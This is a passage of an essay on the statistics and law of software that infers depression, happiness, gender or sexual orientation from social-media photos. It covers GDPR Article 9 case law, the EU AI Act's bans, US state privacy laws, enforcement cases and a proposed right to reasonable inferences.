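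estimated base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If the all-data model's published rates applied to people, the model would flag 53.6% of a population in which 8% are depressed, and the formula would correctly estimate the rate of depression at 8%. But if the model's specificity in that population were 46.8% instead of the published 47.8%, the formula would estimate about 13%, which would look like a surge in depression.

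A study's purpose can also change after it has started. Peng, Chi and Luo could have built their proposed depression warning from photos and scores they already had. A board that approved the scores for a pet study should therefore require the team to return for approval before using them to flag anyone.

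## How the law treats inferred traits

If a person tells a French insurer that they have depression, EU law gives that fact special protection. If software instead inferred the depression from their social-media photos and the insurer bought the result, the inference would get mostly the same protection, even if it was wrong. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection there depends on the state, and often on whether the software measured a face.

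### Guesses under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this includes opinions and assessments. A label such as "happy" is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong, when its holder can link it to someone, for example through a username.

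Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. A company that profiles strangers would usually claim a "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against those people's interests, and it must normally tell them within a month that it is processing their data. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it probably doesn't stop someone from secretly checking a friend's photos for signs of depression.

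Article 9 forbids processing special-category data, including data that reveal someone's ethnicity, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and happiness are not special categories.

The leading case on inferences, C-184/20, came from Lithuania. According to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories*, an official objected to an ethics commission publishing his declaration of private interests online because it included his spouse's name. In 2022 the Court held that the name could indirectly disclose his sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied. It said data can "reveal" a sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

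The later pet study did something similar. Its software estimated the gender of each face and guessed which one was the user's partner, and together these labels imply a sexual orientation. The implication would be false for two sisters who share a flat, but Article 9 would probably still apply. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the article applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

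A spouse's name leaves little doubt about a person's sexual orientation, but a grey photo barely changes the odds of depression. In 2024 the Court extended Article 9 to some uncertain inferences, holding that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else. It has not settled how weak the link between the data and the trait can be. If a slightly higher probability of illness were enough, nearly every photo on Instagram would be health data, and the rule would be unworkable.

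A more sensible approach would treat the photo as ordinary data and the label "depressed" as health data from the moment software produces it. Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, comes close. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats an inference as special-category data if an organisation intends to draw it, however uncertain the result. But the ICO's *Biometric data guidance* does not cover software that sorts people into categories, so it is little help with gender labels or smile scores.

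### Public photos, private conclusions

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court interprets it narrowly, though a company could argue that it covers everything on a public account. In the Meta case, the Court held that what people do on websites and apps counts as public only if they have explicitly chosen, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

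The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024, in a case he brought, the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. Under the final version of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on targeting, from 2021, it also matters whether the person published the sensitive data or someone else published or inferred it.

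Biscuit's owner made some grey photos public, but not a depression diagnosis. The exception for information that people make public themselves would cover a public caption such as "two years since my diagnosis", but probably not a label that software inferred from the colours in the photos. It is even less likely to cover inferences about the man who appears in nine of the photos, because he published nothing.

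A separate exception for researchers requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. German law, for example, lets researchers use special-category data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, researchers can publish a notice instead.

Like the American research rules, EU law therefore doesn't always require researchers to ask for consent. But under EU law, researchers who infer depression from public photos have to justify doing so, while the American exemption for public information may free them from that requirement. The GDPR also covers organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so a Rochester team repeating the pet study today would probably have to comply with it for users there.

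### The reform that nearly dropped inferences

In November 2025 a draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked. It would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait about a specific person. The campaign group that Schrems founded, noyb, argued in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) that this would overturn C-184/20. The draft would have protected people who announced their cancer online but not people who hid it and had it detected by software.

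The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks work phones and notices an employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic. Under the draft, the company could have inferred that the employee was ill and kept that inference on record without the special protection.

The Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data before publishing its proposed GDPR amendments. The head of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The published proposal included a new definition of scientific research, but national governments had removed it from their own draft by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

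Those governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), that position would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, though people would have the right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the GDPR's rules on inferred traits have not yet changed.

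The package also includes a proposed exception to Article 9 for AI development. According to a Council of the EU paper, it would apply only when a developer doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the dataset. The exception wouldn't help someone building a depression classifier, who needs the sensitive data.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates some inferences that software makes from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or walk. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from this data, and biometric categorisation as using it to sort people into groups. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16*, mentions sex, age and personality traits as possible bases for these groups.

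Since February 2025 the Act has banned several practices, including:

- inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build face-recognition databases

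The European Commission's examples of banned practices include software that guesses people's politics from photos on social media and sends them matching political messages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Kosinski's political classifier could not legally be turned into such a product in the EU. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

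Outside the bans, the main duty is to inform people. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 anyone using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation has had to tell the people exposed to it. This works for a camera in a shop but poorly for old photos, because their owners never encounter the software and it's unclear when they would have to be told.

The Act classes any emotion recognition it doesn't ban as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were also due to apply in August 2026, but a separate reform postponed them to December 2027.

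The Act excludes AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. Reece and Danforth's classifier would qualify for this exclusion. The pet studies used Face++, a commercial service, and the Act still covers such tools when researchers use them. The GDPR applies to researchers in either case.

### Three scores under EU law

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average smile score, reported as happiness | Ordinary personal data | Emotion recognition: banned at work and school, notice required elsewhere |
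| Gender label from a face | Ordinary personal data in most cases | Biometric categorisation: allowed with notice |
| Depression score from colours and likes | Health data, so an Article 9 exception is needed | Probably neither emotion recognition nor biometric categorisation |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat concluding that someone is happy as emotion recognition, but not just observing that they are smiling. A broadcaster, for example, may count how often its presenters smile. Peng, Chi and Luo's smile average would become emotion recognition if they called it happiness.

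It is less clear whether the rules cover long-term wellbeing. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act doesn't separate mood from emotion. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's 2026 guidelines on the duty to inform list "a wearable that infers mood" as an example of a system that needs a notice. The duty therefore probably covers mood.

The Act's list of banned inferences does not include gender, so companies may infer it if they tell people. The Act also exempts sorting people when this is a technically necessary part of another service, which may cover face filters. TikTok would struggle to claim this exemption for its gender estimate, because West and colleagues found that the model ran even when the user had chosen no filter.

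People may also be able to correct the label. In *Deldits* (2025), which concerned a trans man's entry in Hungary's asylum register, the Court held that the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data covers gender identity, and that authorities can't demand proof of surgery. If the same reasoning applies to companies, Quaresmini and Zanotti's proposal to let people correct a gender label has some legal force. But the right doesn't help people who don't know they have been labeled, and software with only two gender labels can't store a correct one for Biscuit's owner.

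Reece and Danforth's depression classifier used colour averages, filters, likes, comments and counts of faces. Hardly any of this describes a person's body or behaviour in the AI Act's sense, which is also why the Commission excludes emotions inferred from written text from emotion recognition. A version that scored facial expressions would use biometric data, but its status would still be unclear. The Commission says that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but lists detecting depression among the uses of emotion recognition.

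The ban covers recruitment, so an employer can't scan applicants' selfies to see who looks happy, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from checking whether their photos are grey. From December 2027 the hiring software would be high-risk even so, and the GDPR already requires an Article 9 exception. Explicit consent is the obvious one, but regulators doubt that applicants can give it freely.

A dispute over the term "biometric data" also affects Meta's age checks. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow software to identify a particular person. The AI Act's definition leaves out this condition, and the Commission treats it as broader. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. Meta says its age checks use no biometric data. That may be right under the GDPR's definition, but software that looks for cues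 such as height and bone structure could well use biometric data under the Commission's reading of the AI Act.

### American state laws

California's Consumer Privacy Act (2018) explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or behaviour. Residents can ask a business to disclose, delete and stop selling these inferences. The business doesn't need permission to make them, and the law doesn't cover most universities.

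California's privacy law excludes publicly available information, which since 2023 has included information that a business reasonably believes a person made available to the general public. Public Instagram photos would usually qualify. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose an inference even if it rests on public information, although it need not disclose the public information itself. The opinion doesn't bind courts and predates the broader exclusion, so a company could still argue that an inference drawn from excluded photos is also excluded. The attorney general's view makes more sense, because the person who published the photos didn't publish the inference.

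Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) comes closest to covering the depression score. It protects mental health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect such information unless it is needed to provide a service the person requested. People can sue under the act, and the first private lawsuit, filed against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

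This law also excludes public information, but the derived label seems to be protected, since nobody has published it. The law's research exemption requires an ethics board to approve, monitor and govern the study. A study that a board allowed simply because the posts were public, as happened with the narcissism study in Istanbul, might not qualify.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. It doesn't regulate what software infers, so it wouldn't cover the colour-based depression score.

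Whether the law covers the smile score and the gender label depends on how the software works. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law didn't cover numbers Facebook had computed from the faces of non-users, because the numbers couldn't identify anyone. A tool that only scores smiles might fall outside the law for the same reason. Face++ also grouped pictures of the same person, which is much closer to identification. A company that repeated the later pet study in Illinois would therefore take its biggest legal risk when it picked out the user's face, before it inferred any traits.

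### Enforcement so far

Regulators have punished companies for inferring sensitive traits, though mostly from data other than photos. According to noyb, the Austrian postal service used location and other data to estimate which party people might vote for, then sold their addresses for party mailings. It eventually received a €16 million penalty.

An Austrian man sued the postal service because he was offended that it had linked him to a political party he didn't support. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in his case that a GDPR breach alone doesn't entitle someone to compensation. The person has to show damage, such as distress, but the damage need not be serious. Someone falsely labelled as depressed could rely on this ruling if they found out about the label.

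Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, shared users' data with advertisers. In Norway it argued that this revealed nothing about sexual orientation, since women and straight people could download the app too. The regulator fined it, and Norwegian courts rejected the argument.

In the closest case to a happiness score, Hungary's regulator ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing the emotions of callers and staff in recorded calls. The regulator treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, which suggests that regulators can act against emotion scores without relying on GDPR Article 9 or the AI Act.

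Legal cases about photos have mostly concerned face recognition. Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over software that suggested names for people in photos. Neither case concerned inferring happiness or depression from posted photos.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of these laws control whether someone may make an inference or who may see it, but few require the inference to be sound. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. They pointed to a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data.

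They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

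People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. This proposal would allow profiling with a good enough justification, whereas Ploug's later one would require consent.

An insurer using the colour-based depression score would fail the reliability test, because the score would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. A happiness score would also struggle to pass, since neither pet study compared its scores with what its users reported. Gender labels would pass for most people, so an objection to them would have to be that the purpose didn't justify guessing gender at all.

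One objection is that the law has caught up, because since 2019 the Court has extended Article 9 of the GDPR to indirect inferences, including false ones. Häuselmann's *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (2024) also argues that courts could use the GDPR's existing principle of fairness to judge the substance of what a company does, whereas Wachter and Mittelstadt treat it as little more than transparency. But Häuselmann concedes that the principle's meaning is so elusive that people find it hard to enforce. Article 9 doesn't set a standard of reliability, so it wouldn't help someone who consented to a useless depression test.

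The right to correct inaccurate data doesn't fill this gap, because it's hard to prove that you are not prone to depression. The best feature of Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal is that it would put the burden of proof on the company.

Companies have weaker grounds for withholding their methods as trade secrets since a 2025 ruling on credit scoring. The Court held that a company must explain how it used someone's data in an automated decision. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

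The reliability test favours accurate software, which can do more damage than inaccurate software. A classifier that identified gay men perfectly would pass the test. Only the questions about acceptable data and purposes could stop it, and the answers depend on what a regulator finds acceptable, so they would offer no protection in a country that punishes homosexuality. The AI Act's ban on inferring sexual orientation from biometric data is safer here because nobody has to judge whether the inference was reasonable.

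Legal scholars can also overestimate the software. Häuselmann cites the Instagram depression study as evidence that AI takes sensitive information out of people's control, and repeats the claim that the study's models outperformed general practitioners. A court that believed this might treat a score based on photo colours as a diagnosis. A reliability test would require someone to check the base rate first.
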